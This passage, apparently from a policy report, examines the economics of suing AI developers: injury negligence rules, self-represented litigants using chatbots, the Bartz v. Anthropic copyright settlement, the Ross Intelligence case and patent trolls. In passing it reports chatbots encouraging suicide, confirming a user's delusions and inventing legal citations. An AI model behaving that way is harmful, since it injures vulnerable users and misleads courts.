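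Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have to take reasonable care not to release agents that behave in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He doesn't want a broader duty to prevent emotional or financial harm. A duty to avoid emotional distress could expose a developer to suits for retiring a chatbot that users had grown attached to, as some users said they had with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A duty to avoid enabling fraud could apply to a programmer who taught a teenager to code if the teenager later stole from people.

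Courts have some precedent for this. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over a fraud by one of its employees, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that he was a risk. Ramakrishnan thinks the case against an AI developer is stronger, because the developer made the agent instead of hiring it. The proposal would still do nothing about ordinary bad advice, such as the advice given to the man with the $4,000 tax penalty, because a mistake isn't fraud.

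### Reaching a jury without an expert

A plaintiff who gets into court normally has to show what the developer did wrong, and that takes someone who understands how developers train and test AI models. Many outside experts have ties to the labs that would also be a concern in an auditor. Ramakrishnan adds that university researchers depend on the industry too, so even a lawyer who has obtained the company's files may struggle to find someone who can explain them to a jury.

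A proposed malfunction rule would treat a model's clearly unacceptable behaviour, if it caused an injury, as enough evidence of the developer's carelessness for the case to reach a jury. The plaintiff would not need an expert to identify the test that the developer should have run. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

The idea comes from existing law. If a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, many states let a jury infer that the car was defective even if the buyer can't identify the broken part. Negligence law allows a similar inference for accidents that don't ordinarily happen unless someone was careless. One traditional version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. That requirement fits AI badly because users and other firms also affect what a model does. Ramakrishnan prefers to ask whether this kind of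 accident usually results from carelessness by this kind of company.

He suggests two ways for courts to recognise a malfunction. They could ask whether the model behaved like a person committing a serious crime or intentional tort, or whether it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Either test would cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide or confirmed a psychotic user's delusions about being in danger from relatives. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

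Critics of rules that spare plaintiffs from proving fault argue that requiring this proof benefits the public, because plaintiffs have to uncover the company's internal decisions. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be wrong to make an injured person with a good claim pay for that benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating without the requirement, since evidence of bad conduct can increase the award. The Raine complaint supports him on this point, but it involves a death, so the extra award could be large. Plaintiffs with smaller claims might not look into the company's decisions if they can win without doing so.

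Under the rule, the woman could argue that users clearly expect a health chatbot not to approve a dangerous drug combination. She would then not need an AI expert, but she would still need a kidney specialist to show that the tablets caused her injury, and the defendant could hire its own AI expert. If the rule cut her lawyer's costs from $300,000 to $150,000 and raised her chance of winning from 30% to 50%, the smallest claim worth taking would fall from $3 million to $900,000. Her $500,000 claim would still be too small unless the lawyer could bring the cost below about $83,000 or expected an early settlement.

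The rule would help plaintiffs just as much against small defendants. An open-weight developer or a startup would lose one way of ending a case before trial, so it would have more reason to settle even if it had done nothing wrong.

### Suing without a lawyer

Someone whose claim no lawyer wants might try using a chatbot, which can draft a complaint for almost nothing. More people seem to be suing on their own. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), found that people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits, for many years, and nearly 17% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise coincides with the spread of chatbots, but filing numbers alone don't show how many of these people used AI.

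Before chatbots, people who sued without a lawyer had a poor chance of winning. Mitchell Levy's *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* (2018) put the success rate at about 4% for plaintiffs without a lawyer whose opponent had one, compared with about half when both sides had lawyers. Part of the gap exists because lawyers turn down weak cases, so giving everyone a competent lawyer would not close it completely.

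AI has helped some people in court. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Lynn White, a California tenant, used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help overturn an eviction and avoid tens of thousands of dollars in penalties and overdue rent. But AI also invents cases and quotations, and Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain them. It held several hundred decisions by the end of 2025, and people without lawyers were responsible for more than half of the filings. Judges can strike out such filings and fine the people who submit them. The database includes only failures that a judge noticed and wrote about, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

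White's case was about a tenancy, and both sides had the few documents involved. In an injury suit against an AI developer, the decisive evidence is in the developer's files and the claimant has to pay a medical expert. AI can help with the complaint and the legal arguments about a motion to dismiss, but it can't testify as a medical expert. AI is likely to be most useful for the smallest losses, such as the $4,000 tax penalty. In California, an individual can bring a claim of up to $12,500 in small claims court, where lawyers generally can't appear for either side.

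Whoever has to answer the filings also bears a cost. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to reopen a disability case she had already settled and had produced a stream of meritless motions. An insurer can absorb the expense of answering such motions, but a small developer might prefer to pay a nuisance settlement.

### Who chooses which injuries reach court

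Most attorneys general are elected, and they decide which cases to bring. They understandably choose cases about children, suicide and escaped agents, which attract voters' attention and are strong. But the injured have no say in the claims, the settlement or what the state does with the money. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) describes Democratic attorneys general stepping in where they believe federal enforcement has weakened, while Republicans brought most of the chatbot suits. A resident's protection may therefore depend on who won the state's last election.

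The states' suits also depend on private ones. Iowa's petition cites earlier suits by families against OpenAI, according to Opsahl. If arbitration or legal costs had kept those families out of court, the attorneys general would have had less evidence to start from.

Tech Justice Law describes its work as strategic litigation, which means choosing cases that can change the law or public opinion as well as compensate a client. It and its partners had filed about 16 suits against OpenAI in California by mid-October, including those filed on 14 October. That is enough to affect how courts treat chatbots, but very few for products with hundreds of millions of users. Such a group has more reason to take a sympathetic client with severe injuries and a novel claim than the woman with the kidney injury, whose case might do little to change the law.

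Attorneys general and nonprofits have brought claims over deaths, harm to children and dangers to the public that individuals could not have pursued alone. A court order in one of these cases could protect millions of people who never sue, but the cases are much less likely to compensate someone for a moderate injury. The woman could report the wrong answer to her attorney general, who might use it as an example in a complaint against the developer. Any civil penalty would normally go to the state, and restitution might return what she had paid for the chatbot, but she would still have to pay her medical bills.

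## Copyright suits and what they pay small creators

The freelance writer whose medical guides went into the chatbot's training data may be better placed to sue than the woman with the kidney injury, though the writer has probably lost much less. A licence for the guides might have cost the developer a few hundred dollars, and no lawyer will work for a third of that. But Congress gave copyright owners two advantages that few other injured people have.

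A writer who sues for copyright infringement in the US can seek statutory damages, which the court sets between $750 and $30,000 for each work copied, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. The court can also order the loser to pay the winner's lawyers, an exception to the American rule that each side pays its own. Neither is available unless the writer registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time.

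### The registration rule

Writers own the copyright in a text from the moment they write it, but they normally can't sue over an American work until they register it. They can get statutory damages and legal fees only if they registered before the copying began or within three months of publication. Suppose a lab copied a writer's unregistered guides in 2021 and the writer found out in 2025. The writer could still register and sue, but only for the unpaid licence fee and any profit the lab made from the guides. That profit would be almost impossible to show for a model trained on millions of texts.

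Registering a single work usually costs less than $100, which a novel's publisher can easily afford but which adds up for an illustrator who posts a drawing every day. Three artists sued Stability AI and other makers of image generators in January 2023. That October, Judge William Orrick dismissed the copyright claims of Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz because they had not registered their works. He let Sarah Andersen, who had registered some of her works, proceed with her main claim against Stability AI.

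European countries have no such rule. The Berne Convention, an international treaty, bars its members from making foreign authors' copyright depend on formalities such as registration, so the United States lets foreign authors sue without registering. They still need a timely registration to claim statutory damages.

### One book against the cost of one suit

The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) surveys lawyers about what cases cost, and its *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025) gives these 2024 figures for a copyright suit with less than $1 million at stake.

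| How far the case goes | Median cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial case management | $8,750 | $15,100 |
| Through discovery and motions | $105,000 | $137,300 |
| Through trial and any appeal | $125,000 | $234,300 |
| Settled by mediation | $60,000 | $91,500 |

The averages are rough because only 34 lawyers answered the questions behind them. The median cost of a full trial was $550,000 in 2018. A suit over AI training would probably cost more than an ordinary one, because someone has to establish what the developer copied.

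The most common award in copyright cases is the $750 minimum, according to the court order approving the Anthropic settlement, quoted in the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). At the AIPLA survey's average rate of $525 an hour, that pays for less than an hour and a half of a lawyer's time.

Fee awards narrow the gap but don't close it. Suppose a suit over one registered book costs the median $125,000 and has a 70% chance of success, and a winner has an 80% chance of recovering its legal costs in full. If D is the award, the author and the lawyer together break even when

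0.7 × (D + 0.8 × $125,000) = $125,000.

D is then about $78,600, which a court could award only for wilful copying. If the author registered too late to claim fees, the suit would lose money on average even if the law allowed the $150,000 maximum, because 70% of that is only $105,000.

The defendant still has reason to settle. If its own defence also costs $125,000, fighting a $750 claim over one book to the end would cost it about $195,000 on average. An author who registered in time and can afford a lawyer can therefore make a real threat. An author without money is in a weaker position, and courts can also make a losing author pay the other side's fees.

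### Bartz v. Anthropic

Authors can avoid this problem by suing together. In August 2024, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), they accused it of downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries.

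In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies, according to a summary on the website Record of Record. The authors had lost on the issue most creators cared about, but they still had a claim for piracy on an enormous scale, and the statute provided for damages on each book.

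Alsup then decided who could share in that claim. An eligible book had to have an ISBN or ASIN, the identifying numbers that booksellers and Amazon use, which made it possible to work out which book each file contained. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* on Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about publishing scams, the book's copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded the book. Registration within five years counts as evidence that a copyright is valid, and registration before the download is usually required for statutory damages. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the Authors Alliance observed that no party had asked for this exact definition.

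The settlement covered 482,460 books, about 7% of the number of files Anthropic downloaded. Many of the other files were duplicates, and others were books with no ISBN or no timely copyright registration. Self-published authors had no publisher to register their books for them, and a traditional publisher might not do it either. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a complaint from an author whose first publisher never registered three of her books. She gets nothing for those, and that publisher gets half the money for the two it did register.

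Anthropic's theoretical liability ranged from $362 million, at the minimum of $750 a book, to about $72 billion, at the maximum of $150,000. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. Some authors objected that this was far below the maximum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, replied that courts have often found that very large total awards of statutory damages may violate due process, so a multi-billion-dollar verdict would have been risky for the authors too.

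The lawyers first planned to ask for 20% of the fund, then reduced that to 12.5%. The judge awarded about 6.8%, or $101.56 million, and held back a tenth of that until the lawyers account for the distribution. The award is about $210 for each book on the list, while the median cost of taking one small copyright case through trial is $125,000. The percentage is also far below the third that injury lawyers usually charge. If lawyers come to expect fees this low, they may hesitate to represent smaller groups. For 5,000 musicians with $3,000 each at stake, 6.8% would be about $1 million, for a suit that might take years and win nothing. Courts tend to allow higher percentages when the fund is small, though.

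The administrators wrote to nearly 595,000 potential claimants and reached owners of 99.5% of the listed works. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), people had claimed 264,809 works, 54% of the list, by 19 March 2026, whereas fewer than 10% of eligible people file claims in many class actions. Faisal puts the number of works in the first round of payments at nearly 450,000.

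Those payments began in the week of 23 November 2026, 27 months after the authors sued. The first instalment was $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total. Anthropic was due to pay into the fund until September 2027 (Pawlak 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic*), but its stock-market listing on 19 November brought the last $450 million forward to about 19 December.

By default, an author splits the payment equally with the publisher, which leaves the author $1,101.78 from the first instalment and roughly $1,570 in all. Authors who own all their rights keep the full amount. Textbook authors did not have the default split and had to argue from their contracts, according to the Textbook and Academic Authors Association's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*. The Authors Guild has warned that publishers are contesting authors' shares in many out-of-print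 books, which delays payment.

Some writers are getting settlement money that they were not legally owed. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, owned about 400 of the listed books outright because it had hired people to write them. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) reports that the company is giving the writers its share, about $3,000 a work.

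In *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), some authors said that about $3,100 a title was small compensation for the continuing threat from AI models. But they gave up only claims over copying before 25 August 2025. They sold Anthropic no right to future use and can still sue over anything the models produce. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and says it used neither pirated library to train any model it has released commercially.

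Owners of books that missed the list also keep their claims, but most of those who missed it for lack of a timely registration can't collect statutory damages or legal fees. They also have only three years to sue, although many courts count from when the owner discovered the copying. Authors who registered on time and left the class are better placed, but by March there had been only 350 requests to leave.

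### Creators without a class or a catalogue

Large owners of music, news and books hold work that AI companies want to license in bulk. In May 2024 News Corp agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI, in a deal that its own newspaper, *The Wall Street Journal*, valued at more than $250 million over five years. The big record labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Each settlement came with a licensing agreement.

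An independent musician can't make the same bargain, because negotiating a contract costs a lab roughly the same for one song as for a million, and for one song that would be more than the licence is worth. In June 2025 Tony Justice, a country musician, filed class actions against Suno and Udio on behalf of independent artists. The labels' settlements do nothing for these artists. A class of musicians would also be harder to assemble than the one in *Bartz*, because many independent songs are unregistered and several people may own parts of one recording.

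Licensing deals don't always give individual authors much say either. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 each for a three-year AI licence to a book, which they could refuse, and kept the same amount itself. But the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its material that year, and many of its authors learned of the deal from the press.

GEMA, a German collecting society, licenses music for its member songwriters and sues when someone uses it without paying. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in a GEMA suit that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. The songwriters did not have to register anything, find a lawyer or risk paying OpenAI's legal costs if GEMA lost. American collecting societies do similar work for radio and live performance, but none has comparable authority over AI training.

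Congress did create a cheap forum for people like the freelance writer. The Copyright Claims Board, a panel of three officers at the Copyright Office, opened in June 2022. Filing a claim costs $100, the parties meet online, and neither needs a lawyer. The Board can award up to $30,000 in a case, including statutory damages of up to $15,000 a work, or up to $7,500 for a work the owner registered too late to get statutory damages in federal court.

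The Copyright Claims Board's weakness is that a respondent can opt out within 60 days of receiving the claim, which ends the case and leaves the writer to bring a federal suit or give up. A lab that had copied millions of works would have a strong reason to opt out, since losing one $7,500 case would encourage thousands more. The Board works best against people who would rather pay a modest sum than risk a federal suit, such as a shop owner who used someone's photograph. A small developer who ignored the notice could lose by default, while a lab's lawyers would be unlikely to miss the opt-out deadline.

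### Ross Intelligence

Large owners can also use copyright against small AI companies. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that found court opinions in response to lawyers' questions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, refused Ross a licence, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, a note by the law firm Stevens & Lee. Ross instead trained its system on memos from the company LegalEase, whose writers had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion.

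Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross shut its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In the first substantial ruling, in September 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas decided that a jury should consider whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross had made fair use of them. Two days before the trial, he postponed it and asked for new arguments.

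In February 2025 Bibas reversed himself on most points in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025). He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, mainly because Ross had used the material commercially to build a competitor to Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had claimed infringement of 21,787 headnotes, according to the ABA Journal, and Bibas left the remaining 19,544 for trial.

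On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the fair use ruling, becoming the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressed that it didn't involve generative AI. On 2 December the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross's lawyers said they would ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

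Every ruling on fair use since 2025 has so far gone against Ross, so this is a poor example of a groundless suit destroying an innocent company. But Ross closed more than two years before a judge gave even a provisional answer, and it would have closed even if its defence had been good. A startup in that position has to pay lawyers while persuading investors that their money will go into the product. On appeal, Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein (2025) argued Ross's side in *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms*, on behalf of newer companies in the same business.

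The case also shows that lawyers do not always ignore defendants with no money. A plaintiff who wants damages, such as a patent troll (a firm that makes its money by asserting patents), needs a defendant who can pay. But a company suing a competitor gains if the competitor stops. Thomson Reuters paid its own lawyers and did not need Ross to be rich.

### Can only large labs pay?

Few startups could pay a $1.5 billion settlement, but for Anthropic it was less than 2% of the $81.3 billion in its November stock offering (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026). Anthropic also had time to build a business before it paid, since it downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022 and began paying into the fund in 2025.

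Statutory damages depend on the number of works copied, and an infringer's low revenue or small number of users doesn't lower the minimum. A volunteer group that downloaded the same 482,460 books as Anthropic would ordinarily face the same minimum, $362 million. No lawyer would expect to collect it, but a publisher might still sue to get the group's model off the internet.

A newcomer that follows the law would not have to pay anything close to the settlement amount, because the settlement compensates authors for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company may buy the books and train on them. If buying and scanning cost $15 a book, all the books on the settlement list would cost about $7 million. A well-funded startup could afford that, but most volunteers could not.

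Other courts may not accept Alsup's view. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The Ross decision supports Chhabria's view where a company's product competes with the works it copied. If developers had to license books at the HarperCollins price of $5,000 a title, the same list would cost about $2.4 billion. Only the largest labs could afford that, and the authors would receive more than they did in the settlement.

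A startup that wants to train a model on books therefore can't tell whether the books will cost it $7 million or $2.4 billion, and it may wait years for the Supreme Court or Congress to decide. A frontier lab can train now and set money aside for a settlement. Startups can avoid the problem by building on someone else's model, but whoever trained that model had to take the same risk. A volunteer project that publishes its weights for free has no subscription income to pay authors with later.

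## Patent suits and what it costs to be a defendant

A copyright owner has to show that a developer copied something, as Thomson Reuters did against Ross Intelligence, but a patent owner doesn't. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. A startup that works out a patented method by itself still infringes, and can owe the owner money even if it didn't know the owner existed.

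Patent trolls buy patents to collect that money. Economists call them non-practising entities because they make no products. They filed 55% of American patent suits in 2025 and 90% of those over software, hardware and networking, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*. Unified Patents challenges patents on behalf of companies that trolls sue, so it isn't neutral, but its counts come from court records.

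R Street and a16z fear that lawsuits over AI would drive out small companies. Economists have measured how patent suits affect defendants, so these suits are a good way to test that fear.

### How a patent troll earns money

*Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) uses data on more than 4,000 trolls and finds that they buy about 69% of their patents from other owners. On average, a troll brings about 13 suits over each patent it litigates, compared with about three for a company that makes products. If a troll pays $130,000 for a patent and sues 13 companies, the patent costs it $10,000 a suit, and it can reuse most of the complaint.

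Discovery is also cheap for a troll, because most of the relevant documents show how the accused product works. The defendant may have to search source code, design records and sales figures, while the troll has little beyond a patent and a purchase contract. The troll sells nothing that could infringe the defendant's own patents, so the defendant can't threaten to sue back.

In patent suits generally, the two sides' costs are more even. Half of the lawyers who answered the question in the AIPLA survey said that bringing a patent suit costs about the same as defending one, and the rest split almost equally between saying it costs more and saying it costs less. The survey had no separate question about trolls.

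A patent troll may not need to sue. *Patent Trolls and the Market for Acquisitions* (Dayani, 2023) reports that MPHJ, which claimed a patent on scanning documents straight to email, sent letters demanding payment to more than 16,000 small firms in 2012 and 2013 without filing a suit. Another troll, Lodsys, sent thousands of letters to small developers of iPhone apps.

### What a defence costs

The 2025 AIPLA survey gives these median costs, in 2024, of defending a patent suit by a non-practising entity.

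| Amount at stake | Initial case management | Through discovery and motions | Through trial and any appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $1 million | $35,000 | $200,000 | $550,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $50,000 | $450,000 | $1.35 million |
| $10 million to $25 million | $75,000 | $800,000 | $2.25 million |
| $25 million or more | $125,000 | $1.3 million | $4 million |

The individual numbers are unreliable because only 22 lawyers answered these questions, and AIPLA advises caution with 30 answers or fewer. In the 2022 figures, the median for a full defence of the smallest cases was $750,000. The overall pattern is steadier, with legal costs rising much more slowly than the amount at stake. A full defence costs more than 55% of the stake when the stake is below $1 million, but at most 16% when it is $25 million or more.

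Suppose a patent troll claims $800,000 from a startup and has a 10% chance of winning. Fighting the suit would cost the startup $630,000 on average, with $550,000 in legal costs and $80,000 in damages, so it would save money by settling for anything less. A large company facing a $50 million claim with the same odds would pay $9 million on average, including $4 million in legal costs, and would save money by settling for less than that.

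If the troll's claim is weaker, with only a 5% chance of winning, the large company's limit falls by 28%, to $6.5 million, but the startup's falls by only 6%, to $590,000. The strength of the claim therefore makes little difference to what a small defendant would rationally pay.

These are upper limits, because a defendant can stop spending at any stage. An early ruling is worth more to a startup than a good chance of winning at trial. If a judge would dismiss the claim near the start, the startup might spend about $35,000 on its defence, and it would have no reason to pay a troll much more than that to settle.

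Making the loser pay both sides' costs would also weaken the troll's position. If the troll also spent $550,000 on a case it had a 10% chance of winning, the startup's expected cost would fall from $630,000 to $190,000 (10% of $1.9 million). But a startup that had probably infringed would be worse off. If it had a 70% chance of losing, its expected cost would rise from $1.11 million to $1.33 million.

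The Unified Patent Court, which covers most EU countries, generally makes the loser pay legal costs. Unified Patents counted non-practising entities as 21.8% of claimants in the court's infringement actions in 2025, up from 18.3% in 2024. European courts also allow much less discovery, so the costs rule explains only part of the difference.

American judges can make the loser pay the winner's legal fees in exceptional patent cases, but a defendant may wait years for the order, as Cisco could afford to do. In December 2023 the company asked a Texas court for $73,000 in legal fees from the opposing side, whose lawyer, William Ramey, had a history of weak suits that ended in quick settlements. It also asked the court to stop Ramey from filing patent suits in the district without permission. The judge agreed two years later, and Ramey appealed, according to RPX's *Q4 in Review* (2026).

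### Do settlements follow legal costs?

The best evidence on what defendants pay is *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator. The FTC examined confidential records for 2009 to 2014 from 22 patent assertion firms and their affiliates.

One group in the study typically owned fewer than ten patents and sued before negotiating a licence. McSweeny (2016), then an FTC commissioner, said in *Opening Remarks at Public Policy Forum on PAE Report* that these firms brought 96% of the cases. About 77% of their settlements were below $300,000. A contemporary AIPLA survey put the cost of defending such a suit through discovery at between $300,000 and $2.5 million. The FTC concluded that the cost of discovery, rather than the value of the technology, may determine the size of these settlements.

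IPWatchdog's *Why should litigation costs of the infringer be relevant* (2016) argues against using a defendant's legal bills to decide whether a licence fee is fair. The Heritage Foundation's *The FTC's PAE Study Recommendations* adds that the FTC did not report how much of the money reached independent inventors. The first objection is a good one, because the size of a settlement can't show whether the claim was groundless. A fair licence for a minor invention might also cost less than $300,000.

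### Which companies trolls sue

Cohen and colleagues studied whom patent trolls choose to sue. They couldn't observe whether a company had infringed, but they reasoned that a firm enforcing good patents would have little reason to care how much cash an infringer held. They matched patent suits from 2005 to 2015 with the accounts of American listed companies and compared each company with itself over time, allowing for its size, research spending and number of patents.

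Trolls sued 8.6% of these companies in an average year. When a company's cash rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ, its chance of a troll suit rose to about 16%. Profits from business unrelated to the patent attracted suits almost as strongly as profits from the business accused of infringing. Cash did not attract patent suits from companies that made products or from small inventors who sued for themselves.

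Patent trolls also preferred defendants who were less able to resist. Companies with larger teams of patent lawyers were about 7% less likely to be sued, and those heavily involved in other litigation were 19% more likely.

To measure the damage, Cohen and colleagues compared companies that settled or lost with companies that won or had their cases dismissed. The two groups' research spending had moved in parallel before the suits. Over the two years afterward, spending at the companies that settled or lost was about 20% lower than if it had followed the other group's trend. Companies that lost to a competitor with products showed no such fall. Cohen and colleagues warn, though, that something they couldn't see, such as a company losing interest in research, might explain both the settlement and the cut.

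Defenders of trolls say they protect small inventors who could never afford to sue a large company. Contingency lawyers provide much the same service to injured people. However, an estimate that Cohen and colleagues cite suggests that inventors receive only about five cents of every dollar defendants pay to trolls, whereas about half of what the tort system costs reaches victims.

The study covers only listed companies, most of which can pay a lawyer. Small firms receive most of the demand letters and are the majority of defendants in troll suits, according to research that Dayani cites. In one survey, the targeted firms spent 5% to 24% of a year's revenue dealing with the claim. Patent holders make money both by suing cash-rich companies and by sending thousands of letters to small ones.

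### What happened when states restricted demand letters

Since 2012, Congress has considered several bills against patent trolls but passed none that target demand letters. States acted instead, beginning with Vermont in 2013, and 35 had such a law by the start of 2018. Federal courts control patent law, so the states wrote their laws as consumer protection. These laws let a firm sue the sender of a bad-faith demand, such as one that is vague about the infringement and sets a high price with a short deadline.

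In Vermont the court can award the firm its losses and legal fees, plus a penalty of $50,000 or three times that total, whichever is greater. It can also dismiss a troll's case before discovery, which removes most of the cost that makes settling attractive.

The technology trade group CCIA (2016) doubted that rules on demand letters would be enough, because the FTC had found that patent trolls get most of their licences by suing. States adopted such rules at different times, so economists could compare firms that had just gained protection with similar firms elsewhere.

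*Patent trolls and startup employment* (Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi, 2019) finds that anti-troll laws in 32 states raised employment at high-tech startups by 4.4%, or about one extra job at a firm of 23 people. The main reason was that startups could more easily raise money from venture capital funds and from lenders who accept patents as security. An earlier draft of the paper put the gain at 1.8% for small high-tech firms and found no significant effect at larger firms or outside high-tech industries. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

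Dayani found that after a state passed a law against patent trolls' demand letters, sales of independent small firms to larger ones fell by 5.4%, and by 8.3% in technology. Firms that did sell got a higher price relative to their assets. Sales of subsidiaries, which already had a rich parent company to defend them, did not change. Suits by trolls also fell, but only against small private companies, so the laws seem to have discouraged litigation as well as letters.

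This is the clearest evidence that the cost of defending lawsuits makes an industry more concentrated. Some founders had apparently sold their firms because a bigger company could protect them. Buyers lost from the change. When they announced the purchase of a technology firm covered by a new law, their shares did 1.4% worse than before the law, a difference of about $29 million for a typical listed buyer.

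*Legal Shields, Hidden Costs*, a less favourable study, followed 900 information technology firms from 2012 to 2019 and found that they patented more after their states passed laws on patent demands. However, the whole increase was in improvements to technology they already had. Patents in new areas did not increase on average, and firms that expected high compliance costs explored new areas less. The laws apply to anyone who sends a patent demand, including a small inventor with a good claim, who must now prepare a more careful letter and risk a dispute over good faith.

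### Cancelling the patent at the Patent Office

Since 2012, a company accused of infringement has also been able to ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel the patent through a procedure called inter partes review. The company argues that earlier patents or publications show the invention was not new or was obvious. If the office finds the argument strong enough to justify a review, a panel of specialist judges hears both sides and rules on the patent. The review involves no jury and far less discovery than a court case.

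For a computer or electrical patent, the AIPLA survey puts the median cost at $150,000 to file the petition and $355,000 through the hearing, before the office's fees. That is good value for a company facing a $4 million defence against a claim of $25 million or more, but poor value for a startup facing a claim below $1 million, which could defend itself in court through discovery for $200,000. If a troll offers to settle for $100,000, the startup won't spend $150,000 just to file the petition.

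A successful review also helps every other company the troll might have sued, but the company that petitions for it pays the full cost. Large companies that face many suits can justify the expense more easily. The most frequent petitioners in the third quarter of 2026 were Samsung, Apple and Google, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026).

Review became much harder to get in 2025. The patent office refused a record 607 petitions on procedural grounds, more than seven times as many as in 2024, without deciding whether the patents were valid. Among petitions against trolls' patents, the share that led to a review fell from 64.6% in the first quarter to 33.6% in the last. John Squires, who became director in September, began deciding every petition himself.

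In October 2025 the patent office proposed a rule requiring any company that wanted a review to give up arguing anywhere else that the invention was old or obvious. The office would also refuse a review if it or a court had already upheld any of the patent's claims, even in a dispute with someone else. A startup could lose its chance at a review because an earlier defendant had argued badly.

The rules were still not final in mid-October 2026, according to McDermott's *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (2026). Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* reported that a White House agency had held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents.

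Companies have responded by asking for fewer reviews. They filed 57 petitions in the second quarter of 2026, the fewest ever, and 98 in the third. Many turned to re-examination, an older procedure in which an examiner looks at the patent again and the challenger mostly takes no further part, but challenges of all kinds were still 27% lower in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier.

Since 16 November 2026, PTAB judges have again decided whether a petition is strong enough to justify a review (Quinn, 2026, *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*). Squires can still refuse a petition for other reasons. He considers, among other factors, whether the petitioner manufactures in the United States, which helped Tesla in June (McDermott, 2026, *Squires Says Tesla IPRs on Vehicle Gear Selection Control Patents Can Proceed*). That factor doesn't help a software startup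 or a volunteer group that publishes a model, because neither has a factory.

Supporters of the restrictions also say they are protecting small companies. *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), by C4IP, an advocacy group for patent owners, reports that more than 80% of reviews run alongside a court case about the same patent, and that more than half of petitions are one of several against a single patent. An inventor who defeats one challenger can face another the next month and have to pay for new lawyers and expert reports. A large company could keep this up until the inventor ran out of money. Coke Morgan Stewart, the official who designed the 2025 restrictions, left the Patent Office at the end of July 2026 to become a lobbyist for C4IP.

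Small firms therefore suffer on both sides of these disputes. Cheaper reviews would help both startups accused of infringement and inventors defending patents, but changing how often the patent office grants reviews only moves the burden from one group to the other.

### Could injury suits over AI work like patent suits?

An AI injury suit resembles a patent troll's suit in some ways. Like a troll, the woman with the kidney injury has few documents to hand over, while the chatbot's maker has many. Courts have not settled what counts as a defective AI model, just as nobody can be sure what a vague software patent covers. Both uncertainties make a defendant more willing to settle.

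Patent suits and AI injury suits differ more than they resemble each other. A patent claim doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, and a firm can buy one, while most American states don't allow people to sell a personal injury claim. Lawyers can advertise for clients and file many similar complaints, so weak injury claims may still arrive in large numbers, but each one needs a person who was hurt and evidence that the AI caused it. A patent troll can add another defendant by changing the name on a complaint, but the lawyer for a patient with kidney damage has to pay a kidney specialist even if another patient has already sued.

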